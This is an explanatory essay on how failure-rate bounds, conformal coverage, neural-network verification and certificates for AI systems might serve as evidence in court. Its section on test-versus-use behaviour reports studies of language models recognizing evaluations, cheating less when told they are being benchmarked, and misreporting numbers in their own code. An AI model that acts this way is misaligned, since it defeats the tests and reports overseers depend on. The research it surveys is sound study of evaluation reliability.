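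Researchers have also applied conformal methods to language models. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a filter for AI-written scientific summaries that flags citations that do not support the text. The target was to catch 90% of these citations. With 25 calibration examples, a conformal cut-off caught 92% on average, while a simple cut-off without the small-sample correction caught 85%. With 200 examples, both caught about 90%. The catch rate alone does not show that the filter is useful, because a filter that flagged every citation would also catch all the unsupported ones.

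### What coverage could prove in court

Coverage measures how often a system's set of possible answers includes the correct one, so it is most relevant to duties to warn or to refer a case to a human. Cotton, who is critical of other uses of conformal prediction, thinks it is often ideal for making shortlists and for deciding when a system should not answer. For example, a hospital could require nurses to call a doctor whenever the system's list of possible diagnoses includes heart attack. Calibration on heart attack patients would support that rule, but 90% coverage across all patients would not, because the system could still omit heart attack from the list for many patients who are having one.

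The developer also has to describe the guarantee accurately. Saying "This patient's diagnosis is 90% likely to be on the list" overstates it, because the 90% is an average over all patients. If the developer's own audit found only 70% coverage for diabetic patients over 60, a warning that gave only the average would omit the figure the nurse most needed.

Coverage does not establish that harm is rare. A diagnostic system with exactly 90% coverage leaves the true diagnosis off the list for about 100 of every 1,000 patients. If all 100 have minor sprains, the omissions may do little damage, but if ten are having heart attacks, some of them may die.

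The 90% guarantee also cannot establish what happened to the man in the waiting room. If his list included heart attack, the system gave a warning, and the dispute will probably be about what the nurse did with it. If the list left it out, he was one of the patients the guarantee allows the system to get wrong. His case alone would not disprove the guarantee, but the omission could be unacceptable even if the guarantee holds.

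A record of coverage in actual use could matter more to his claim. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict kidney disease, coverage fell to between 22% and 25% on patients from a different source, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave almost every patient a single answer, which was wrong about three times in four. A hospital that regularly compared its lists with confirmed diagnoses would notice such a drop, and its records would help show when the hospital, or a developer with access to them, should have known the system was no longer reliable.

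## Verified robustness

Failure rates and coverage are averages, so they allow for some patients to get a wrong result. A proof of robustness covers every input in a stated range, without exception. The simplest version takes one input x and a distance r, and claims that:

for every input x′ within distance r of x, the system gives the same output as for x

Suppose the triage system works from a patient's pulse, temperature and other measurements. The developer might prove that, for one patient, errors of up to five beats per minute in the pulse and half a degree in the temperature could not change the ranking, even in combination. Testing a sample of nearby values would not establish this, because an untested combination could still give a different result. A developer can also prove other properties, for instance that the system never ranks a patient with chest pain as non-urgent, whatever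 the other entries are.

### Exact verification

Many neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For any fixed choice of which units pass on zero, verification reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. But each unit can be in either state, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

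Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid trying most combinations of on and off units in a network. Their program assumes that a unit is on or off only when it cannot make progress otherwise, and it goes back if the assumption leads to a contradiction. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had explored replacing the system's two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 networks of 300 units each. The program usually had to fix the states of only a few dozen units at a time. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

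No known method is fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions. A network can encode such a list, with one input for each value and an output that reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

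Verifiers have become much faster. In 2017, one of the ten ACAS Xu properties took nearly three hours per network on average, and the program ran out of time on four networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

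The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool proved all 18 properties set for this network, although some allowed a change to only one pixel. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that attempted the same network the year before.

The type of network matters as much as its size. Large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify. The image-classifying transformers in the 2026 competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and a language model with a billion parameters is about 13,000 times as large. The winning tool proved 123 of the 200 properties for these transformers. Another tool reported proofs of all 200, but the test's organizers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the test could not show whether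 the tool reports proofs of false properties.

A verifier is software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, which its developers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none. Many verifiers also treat numbers as exact, while computers round them, so a network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require proofs that a separate program can check. A court would have good reason to want the same, since it could then rely on a small checking program instead of a complicated verifier.

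### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analyzing the network's interior. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The most common label becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" system. Moving the original image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so a label that wins by a wide margin cannot lose at once. The smoothed system's output is guaranteed to stay the same within this radius:

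radius = s × Φ⁻¹(pA)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and pA is a lower bound on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that chance into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If s = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a move of distance d lowers the label's share of the copies to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s). In this example, the share is still at least 87% after a move of 0.3. At 0.58 it could fall to 50%, and another label could win.

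Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so the developer estimates it by counting, using the same exact binomial method that gives a bound on a failure rate. The developer first has to pick a label using a separate sample. If 688 new noisy copies all get that label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99. Because the certificate applies a theorem to a statistical estimate, it can be false. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate each time. A hospital that certified 3,000 scans this way could expect up to three false certificates.

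More copies increase the radius only a little. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the radius at this noise level cannot exceed about 0.95. More noise allows a larger radius but hides details the network uses. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet photographs, the system with s = 0.25 was right 67% of the time, and 49% of its answers were both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With s = 1, it was right only 44% of the time.

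The guarantee also covers only the smoothed system, not the original network. A developer who certified the smoothed version but sold the original because it is faster would have no certificate for its product. The smoothed version has to run the network on many copies of each image, and it gives no answer when the vote is too close. This happened 12% of the time with 100 copies per image and 1% with 10,000.

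### Statistical estimation with RoMA

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) fits a normal distribution to a network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It estimates what share of small random changes to an input would cause an error, whereas exact verification establishes whether any small change would. That share may be more useful when the changes are accidental, such as dust on a lens or a nurse's typing mistakes. It is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who will look for the one change that works. Levy, who developed RoMA with Guy Katz, the lead author of *Reluplex*, describes it as a measure of ordinary reliability, not of resistance to attack.

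An extension called gRoMA covers a whole category, such as images of pedestrians. It draws random images from the category, runs RoMA on each one the network classifies correctly, averages the results, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin accounts for the limited number of images, but not for errors in the fitted curves. Also, because gRoMA leaves out misclassified images, a network could fail to recognize a quarter of all pedestrians and still get an excellent score.

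The best evidence for RoMA comes from the ACAS Xu networks, which are small enough for a program to calculate the exact share of harmful changes. According to Levy, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact figures and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours and failed to finish within a day on slightly larger networks. That is good accuracy for a network that fails on 5% of altered inputs. But if the 1% means one percentage point, the result does not show that RoMA can distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000, which regulators of dangerous systems need to do.

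If the scores do not follow a normal distribution, RoMA rescales them with a standard transformation and tests them again. When researchers introduced random single-letter typos into text for language models, the scores often failed even the second test. The estimates were still close in two cases where the researchers could count every possibility. RoMA estimated 94.44% robustness against a true figure of 94.61% in the first, and slightly overstated robustness in the second, at 93.94% against 93.84%. Levy accepts that RoMA cannot support a formal certificate when the test fails, however accurate its estimates may seem.

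The developer can then count every possible change, which is rarely feasible, or look for a narrower set of changes that passes the test. Levy suggests replacing typing errors with substitutions of similar meaning, for example. This makes the mathematics valid, but the resulting certificate covers only synonyms, and a hospital whose nurses type in a hurry needs to know how the system handles typing errors. Even when the scores pass, random sampling can miss a small cluster of inputs on which the system fails badly.

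### From a formal property to a legal duty

A court will want to know whether the system was safe for the people it served, and robustness alone does not show that. A triage system that ranked every patient as non-urgent would be robust however much its inputs changed, but it would miss every urgent case. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the answer is both correct and provably stable. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 83.5% of them correctly, but a verifier could prove the answer both correct and stable for only 66.0% when every color value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classified 57.2% correctly, and its answers were provably correct and stable for 35.5%. A developer who chose the second network for its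 robustness would have to explain why it was safer, since it makes many more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

Mathematical distance also poorly reflects the changes a product encounters in use. In the smoothing example, the radius of 0.58 covers an attacker changing one color value by 148 steps out of 255. But brightening a whole photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by a single step, which nobody would notice, moves it a distance of about 1.5. The certificate does not cover that change, although a passing cloud alters a camera's image far more. One set of problems in the 2026 competition does test physical movement, using cameras that a robot might carry indoors. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but these allowed the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimeter.

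The ACAS Xu proofs come closer to a legal question because the networks' inputs are distances, speeds and angles. A pilot and a judge can both understand a statement about every aircraft within a certain distance on a collision course. Somebody still has to decide whether the property is the right one. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but the behavior later turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample to a formal property is therefore not necessarily evidence of a defect.

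For language models, there is no agreed formal statement of "harmful advice" that a verifier could check. The competition includes an attempt to work around this. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one about medical safety and one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, they generated rewordings, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that a small network put every point in the box in the correct class. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and disproved it for the other 662.

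Neither result has a clear meaning outside the mathematics. A counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence anyone could write, and a patient may phrase a dangerous question in a way that falls outside the box. The network is also only a filter that recognizes certain kinds of sentence, so a proof about it would not establish that a chatbot's reply was safe.

Robustness proofs could be more useful in a dispute about one person. Suppose the nurse measured the heart attack patient carelessly, and the developer blames her entries for the wrong ranking. An expert could replay the case with the correct values if they were known, but perhaps the experts can agree only on a range for each of ten measurements. With 30 possible values for each, there would be about 590 trillion combinations. A verifier might prove that the system would have ranked him as non-urgent for all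 of them, in which case the nurse's carelessness made no difference to the ranking. Unlike a general failure rate, this proof would be evidence about what happened to him. Such a proof requires a fairly small network with numerical inputs, and agreement on the ranges.

### Proofs about program code

Proofs about ordinary programs avoid many of these difficulties because engineers can often state exactly what they want. Reading memory outside the area reserved for a program is an error under the rules of its programming language, regardless of who uses the program or why. A doctor has to judge whether a triage network missed an emergency, because that error has no such definition in terms of the numbers the network receives.

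Such proofs used to take a lot of work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write some of these proofs, which reduces the work. If a bug in the code makes the property false, the property can't be proved until someone fixes the bug. Each proof also applies only within precise limits. It might rule out crashes from memory errors, for example, but only if the program does one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size.

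The triage developer could use this kind of proof for the code around the network. The developer might prove that the program never drops a patient from the queue or attaches one patient's ranking to another's record. Either fault could injure someone, just as a bad ranking could. The proof would directly address an allegation of such a fault, but not a claim that the network itself had misjudged a patient's symptoms.

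Courts have not yet ruled on machine-checked proof certificates. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes one for assessing how closely a product matches the elements of a patent claim. A machine-learning system scores each match, and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies the calculations that follow. Koomullil compares this to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures someone types in. If the system scores a match at 0.9 when the product lacks that element, the certificate will confirm a wrong conclusion. So far Koomullil has tried the method only on an invented patent claim.

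Lean's basic check can accept an incomplete proof, because an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Koomullil therefore also requires a list of every assumption behind the proof and rejects any certificate that depends on an unapproved one. An opposing expert in court could run both checks in minutes, but would need longer to establish that the theorem describes the version of the software the hospital was using.

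## The conditions on which a guarantee depends

The arithmetic behind a failure-rate bound is rarely disputable, so an opposing lawyer will attack the conditions the bound depends on. The triage developer's bound of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the test patients resemble the hospital's patients, the system has not changed since the test, and the developer would have reported the test whatever its result. The system must also behave the same way in tests as in use, and somebody reliable must decide what counts as a miss.

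deVadoss would write such conditions into the certificate itself. The resulting "conformance claim" names the exact version of the system, the mix of cases it will face, a limit on its failure rate and a confidence level. It also sets an expiry and a fallback, such as triage by nurses, for when the claim lapses. deVadoss adds five mechanisms to stop developers and auditors from gaming the claim, but all the numerical evidence for them is synthetic. It comes from simulations, not from tests of real AI systems.

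### Representative cases

A developer who chooses the mix of test cases can lower the measured failure rate without improving the system. Suppose the triage system misses an emergency in 0.02% of patients who arrive with injuries and 0.5% of patients who arrive ill. If 30% of the hospital's patients are ill, the overall miss rate is 0.164%. If the developer declares that only 10% are ill and tests on that mix, the rate falls to 0.068%, and the chance of getting through 3,000 patients without a miss rises from 0.7% to 13%.

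deVadoss gives a limit on how much a false declaration can hide:

hidden failure rate ≤ share of cases misdeclared × (highest rate − lowest rate)

Here the limit is 0.2 × 0.48%, or 0.096 percentage points, which equals the gap between the two overall rates. An expert could work out the misdeclared share from the hospital's records. The highest failure rate for any type of patient is harder to establish, and the two sides would probably dispute it.

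To discourage false declarations, deVadoss would have a regulator compare the declared mix with actual arrivals and charge a penalty based on a scoring rule. For each arrival, the regulator takes the declared share of every patient type, subtracts 1 from the share of the type that arrived, then squares all the numbers and adds them up. The average score over many patients is lowest if the developer declared the true shares. If 30% of patients are ill, declaring 10% raises the average by 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

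No finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice. Halving a small lie roughly halves the developer's gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough lie is still profitable. Larger penalties do limit how much developers hide. deVadoss's bound on the hidden failure rate halves each time the penalty quadruples. In the simulations, developers with unacceptable systems obtained a certificate 46% of the time when there was no penalty. When the weight on the penalty was ten times the value of the certificate, they obtained one about 0.2% of the time, the same rate as honest developers with unacceptable systems.

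The regulator can impose this penalty only if it can see the actual cases. The penalty might also fall on an honest developer, because a hospital with fast triage may attract more people with minor injuries. deVadoss leaves that problem open.

Even a test whose cases match the mix seen in use can miss a high failure rate in a small group. deVadoss simulates a system that must fail in fewer than 5% of cases. It fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total, and in 2% of all others. The system passes a test of 400 random cases, about four of them from the group, 85% of the time, and it almost always passes a test of 1,600. Certifying the system for the group would take about 312 cases from it, or about 31,200 random cases. A developer who can identify the group's cases in advance could sample them directly instead.

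The cases must also be independent. If the developer made 3,000 test cases by rewording 300 patient records ten times each, the system may have had little more than 300 independent chances to fail. A test with no failures would then support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1%, not 0.1%.

### A system that stays the same

A bound applies to the version the developer tested. A model update, a new tool or a change to the standing instructions can alter the system's behavior. Levy cites research in which small changes to a prompt's form, but not its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. After edits like these, a developer cannot assume that a bound of 0.1% still holds.

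deVadoss would put a digital fingerprint in the certificate, a short code that changes if anything in the certified configuration changes. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and deVadoss would count every change as one, even the repair of a security flaw. But the fingerprint misses changes outside the recorded configuration, such as new thermometers at the hospital.

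Patients and hospitals change even if the software does not, so the claim expires after a set number of cases, and somebody monitors failures until then. In deVadoss's simulations, when the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, it raised an alarm within 1,000 cases in just 45% of runs. If a triage system went from missing 1 patient in 2,000 to missing 1 in 500, the change would be much harder to detect, so a monitored system still has to be retested.

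After an alarm or an expiry, the fallback takes over. deVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only the system's failures will always favor the switch, because the count leaves out the harm the fallback does. Suppose the system has deteriorated until it fails in 8% of cases, while nurses fail in 1%. Switching to nurses prevents 7 failures per 100 patients. If the longer wait does those 100 patients as much harm as 10 failures, they are worse off even though the incident count has fallen.

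A certificate's expiry could also matter in court. An aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate stays effective only while its owner maintains the aircraft under the applicable rules, and deVadoss wants AI certificates to lapse in a similar way. If a regulation required this, a hospital that kept using the triage system after expiry would breach a fixed legal duty, so the patient would not have to argue about what a reasonable hospital would have done.

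### One test, reported whatever the result

Suppose a developer tests ten unacceptable systems, each with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A court that sees only the successful certificate cannot tell that it came from ten attempts. If the court knew, an expert could split the 5% among the ten tests, and the developer would need about 5,300 patients without a miss to support the same bound of 1 in 1,000.

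A developer could also restart the count after every miss. A system that misses 1 emergency in 500 patients has only a 0.25% chance of getting through a given set of 3,000 without a miss. But restarting will produce a clean run of 3,000 after about 200,000 patients on average, which might take the software only hours with stored records. The last 3,000 results would look the same as those from an honest test. A developer can answer this suspicion by filing the test plan with a regulator beforehand, including the number of patients and the pass mark.

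Certificates that expire have to be renewed through repeated tests, so somebody has to decide how much error to allow in each test. One option is to halve the allowance every time, which keeps the chance of ever issuing a false certificate below 5%. Another is to allow 5% in every test. A third, called alpha-investing, raises the allowance for later tests after each pass and reduces it after each failure, which roughly limits the share of issued certificates that are false. deVadoss simulated 24 successive tests of 400 cases each, in which 30% of the systems were just bad enough to be unacceptable.

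| Rule | Acceptable systems that passed | Runs with at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 21% | 1% |
| 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

Halving soon makes the test so strict that even good systems cannot pass. deVadoss dismisses the fixed 5% because it guarantees nothing over a series of tests, although in this simulation it did slightly better than alpha-investing on both measures. If nearly all the systems were bad, however, most of the certificates issued under the fixed 5% could be false.

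A firm might also split one product into several to get a new allowance for each. To prevent this, deVadoss would give the whole firm a single allowance to divide among its products.

### The same behavior in tests as in use

Suppose a system with a true miss rate of 0.002 recognizes 90% of test cases and makes no mistakes on them. Its miss rate in the test is only 0.0002, and its chance of a clean test is:

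(1 − 0.0002)^3000 ≈ 0.55

If it behaved normally throughout, the chance would be 0.0025. The developer would need ten times as many test patients to expose this system, and no number of test patients would expose a system that recognized every test.

A small network that receives only a pulse and a temperature has little information for telling a test from real use, but language models read whole conversations and often can tell. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better in each of the three companies' model families.

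The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some new models before companies release them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model was suspicious in nearly every run, but we would need the same figure for real use to know whether it can tell tests from real use.

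Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two older Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, but brought the subject up unprompted in only 2.3% of cases. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%. An auditor who searched Opus 4.6's written reasoning for signs of suspicion would therefore have missed most of the cases in which it recognized a test.

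Recognizing a test undermines the bound only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous runs. The two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways. An experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, is better evidence of cause. When the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But peralice used a single task and calls the result tentative.

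OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. A test can therefore also overstate a failure rate, in which case the developer may be the one to object to it.

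An expert correcting a bound would have to know how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

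### Secret samples of real cases

deVadoss proposes to hide the test inside ordinary use. Before the next 100,000 patients arrive, for example, an independent auditor picks 3,000 of them at random by arrival number and publishes the list in a coded form that fixes the choice without revealing it. Once the system has ranked everyone, the auditor discloses the list, and doctors judge those 3,000 cases. The system cannot treat the chosen patients better because nothing marks them out, and they are automatically a random sample of the real mix. deVadoss calculates the difference for a system that fails in 6% of cases against a limit of 5%. If it recognizes every ordinary test case and fails 60% less often on them, it passes 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the secret audit.

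The drawback is that 100,000 patients go through an uncertified system. The hospital could avoid this by running the system in the background while nurses make the decisions, provided the system cannot tell that they are doing so. The result also covers only the audit period. A system that could tell when audits had ended might behave well only until then, so the auditor would have to keep sampling.

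OpenAI has tried a version that can be used before a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The new model suspected it was being tested about as often as models do in real use. Most predicted rates of misbehavior were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one type of cheating per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2.

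This 21-fold error came mainly from differences between the replay and the real environment, which a confidence level calculated from the sample does not cover. The method also requires private conversations, although Williams and colleagues found that public chat collections gave weaker but still useful predictions, so an outside auditor could start with those.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

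A secret sample is worthless if the developer controls the judging, and deVadoss accepts that statistics cannot solve this. Suppose the reviewers notice only half of all missed emergencies. A system with a true miss rate of 0.2% then appears to have a rate of 0.1%, and its chance of completing a test of 3,000 patients with no recorded misses rises from 0.25% to 5%. Such a result therefore supports a bound of 0.2% instead of the apparent bound of 0.1%. If somebody has measured what share of failures the reviewers catch, an expert can correct the apparent bound by dividing it by that share.

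Automated judges need the same check. AISI used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to test a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower limits. In the OpenAI study, one of the company's own models graded every outcome. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but any kind of failure the grader overlooks will be missing from both.

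People can be misled as well. peralice at first thought an automated grader was wrongly accusing Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's description of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Reviewers should judge a system by records of what it did rather than by its explanation.

Some cases are open to argument even with complete records. A patient who waited 40 minutes with a heart attack and recovered fully could count as a miss or not, and a developer who decides such cases after seeing them can keep the number of misses at zero. It is safer to define a miss in writing before the test and to have doctors judge the cases without knowing how the system ranked each patient.

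deVadoss would also grade the auditor. The auditor states an expected failure rate, and the regulator scores it against the secret sample with a squared-error rule that rewards stating the true rate. This works only if somebody other than the auditor judges the cases.

### Questions for a court or auditor

The party offering an assurance usually has the records needed to answer these questions, and a court can give the figure less weight if answers are missing.

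- Where did the test cases come from, and who compared them with the cases the system meets in use?
- How many of them were independent, and how many came from the claimant's own group?
- Which version did the developer test, with which instructions and tools, and what has changed since?
- When does the assurance expire, and what would end it sooner?
- How many tests did the developer run, on how many versions, and did it fix the number of cases and the pass mark in advance?
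- Could the system tell that it was in a test, and has anyone measured its behavior when it could not?
- Who decided what counted as a failure, who paid them, and what share of known failures did they catch?

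## When courts admit evidence of reliability

In an American jury trial, an expert can present the triage developer's bound to jurors only if the judge first finds the testimony reliable enough. The rules for that decision grew out of cases about lie detectors, drugs and tires. They leave judges considerable discretion, but a well-run test already provides much of what the rules require.

### From Frye to Kumho Tire

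In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted to show that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., excluded the test because it had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". New York, California and several other states still use versions of this rule.

Under *Frye*, the exact binomial bound on a failure rate should pass easily, because statisticians have used it since 1934. A PAC-Bayes bound is less certain to pass. Learning theorists accept the mathematics, but a judge might decide that the relevant field is medical software testing, where few people have used such bounds. The choice of field can also make the rule too lenient, because a field made up only of a method's promoters will always accept the method.

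The US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), an earlier stage of the Bendectin litigation. It told trial judges to examine the expert's method for themselves and suggested five factors:

- whether the method can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential rate of error
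- whether there are standards that control how people use it
- whether it is generally accepted

No factor is decisive, and the Court set no maximum error rate. It also required the testimony to fit the dispute. The Court explained that knowledge of the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless science supported such a link.

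*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) dealt with the step from data to conclusion. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses. The trial judge excluded the experts, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion". An expert on AI could face the same objection after estimating a failure rate of one in a billion from a few hundred samples and a fitted curve.

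In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience instead of science. A tire analyst had concluded that a blown-out tire was defective, mainly by looking at it and feeling it. The Court said that an expert must show the same intellectual rigor in court as specialists in the field do in their ordinary work, and that judges may use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the case. Many AI safety assessments come from testers who spend days trying to make a system misbehave and then give an overall opinion. Under *Kumho*, such a tester would have to explain how the attempts support the opinion.

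### The burden under Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires the witness to be a qualified expert whose knowledge will help the fact-finder. The testimony must be based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The 2023 amendment wrote an existing burden of proof into the rule. The Supreme Court had applied the preponderance standard to questions of admissibility in 1987, but many courts had overlooked it. Furman reports that the federal advisory committee now wants to state the same standard in Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary questions about evidence generally. In May 2026, the committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on the change.

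The burden of proof matters when the records are incomplete. Suppose the developer cannot show whether it picked the 3,000 patients at random or left out difficult ones, and the judge thinks both equally likely. The developer has then failed to show that its data are sufficient, and the patient does not have to prove that the developer cheated. If the patient's own expert retests the system and finds a higher failure rate, the patient has the same burden for that test.

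The "more likely than not" standard applies to whether the evidence meets the rule's requirements, not to how often the AI system is right. A judge could find that a test reliably measured a 40% failure rate and admit the result as evidence that the system was dangerous.

### A failure-rate bound under each requirement

Suppose a statistician testifies for the developer that, with 95% confidence, the triage system misses an emergency in at most 1 patient in 1,000. She is qualified to calculate that bound but not to decide which of the patients sent to wait had emergencies, so the developer will probably need a doctor to testify as well.

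Her testimony helps the jury if the patient alleges that the system misses too many emergencies, but not if the parties disagree only about whether earlier treatment would have prevented his injury.

A small sample can be sufficient data, because the bound computed from it already accounts for its size. A test of only 300 patients with no failures, for example, supports an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. But the bound does not account for missing information. If nobody followed up a third of the patients sent to wait, the statistician cannot correct the count with a formula, and the judge would have good reason to exclude the result.

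The exact binomial method should satisfy the requirement of reliable principles, because anyone can test it by simulation and its rate of false bounds is known. A bound from RoMA would be harder to defend if the network's scores had failed RoMA's check for a normal distribution.

Most of the difficulty will be in applying the method to the case. The statistician would have to show that the hospital was using the version she tested, on a similar mix of patients. She would also have to claim no more than the bound supports. If she told the jury that there was a 95% probability that the system was safe, or a 99.9% probability that it ranked this patient correctly, her application of the method would be unreliable, even though the method itself is reliable. A judge can exclude those statements and still admit the bound.

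Once the judge finds that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements, the jury weighs any remaining criticisms. The patient could still argue that the hospital's patients were slightly older than those in the test. Rule 403 separately allows the judge to exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. People easily mistake a confidence level for the probability that a claim is true, so a careful judge might require the expert to explain the difference.

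Rule 702 does not require 95% confidence. At 90%, the same clean test supports a bound of about 1 in 1,300. The 90% and 95% bounds are equally sound, but an expert who reports only the more favorable one should expect questions about the other.

### Two meanings of "error rate"

*Daubert*'s error rate is the error rate of the expert's method. When a prosecutor offers a facial recognition match, the AI system is the method, so the judge needs the system's failure rate. In the triage case, the system is the subject of the dispute and the method is the test used on it, so the judge needs to know how often such tests produce a false bound. For the exact method on a random sample, this happens at most 5% of the time, provided the reviewers catch every miss. A lawyer who told the judge that the expert's method had an error rate of 0.1% would be confusing the system's failure rate with the test's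 error rate.

The committee's note to the 2023 amendment of Federal Rule of Evidence 702 encourages judges in forensic cases to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, preferably from studies of how often it gives correct results. But a system may have no single error rate. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. The rate also depends on how similar two faces must be for the software to report a match, a threshold the user can often change. An error rate is therefore useful to a court only if it was measured at the settings used in the case and on people similar to those involved.

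### DNA software as a precedent

Courts have already had to judge software that turns difficult data into a number. When several people touch an object, their DNA mixes, and an analyst often cannot separate the profiles by eye. Probabilistic genotyping software evaluates many combinations of profiles that could have produced the mixture and reports a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the laboratory's readings if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by their probability if an unknown person contributed instead.

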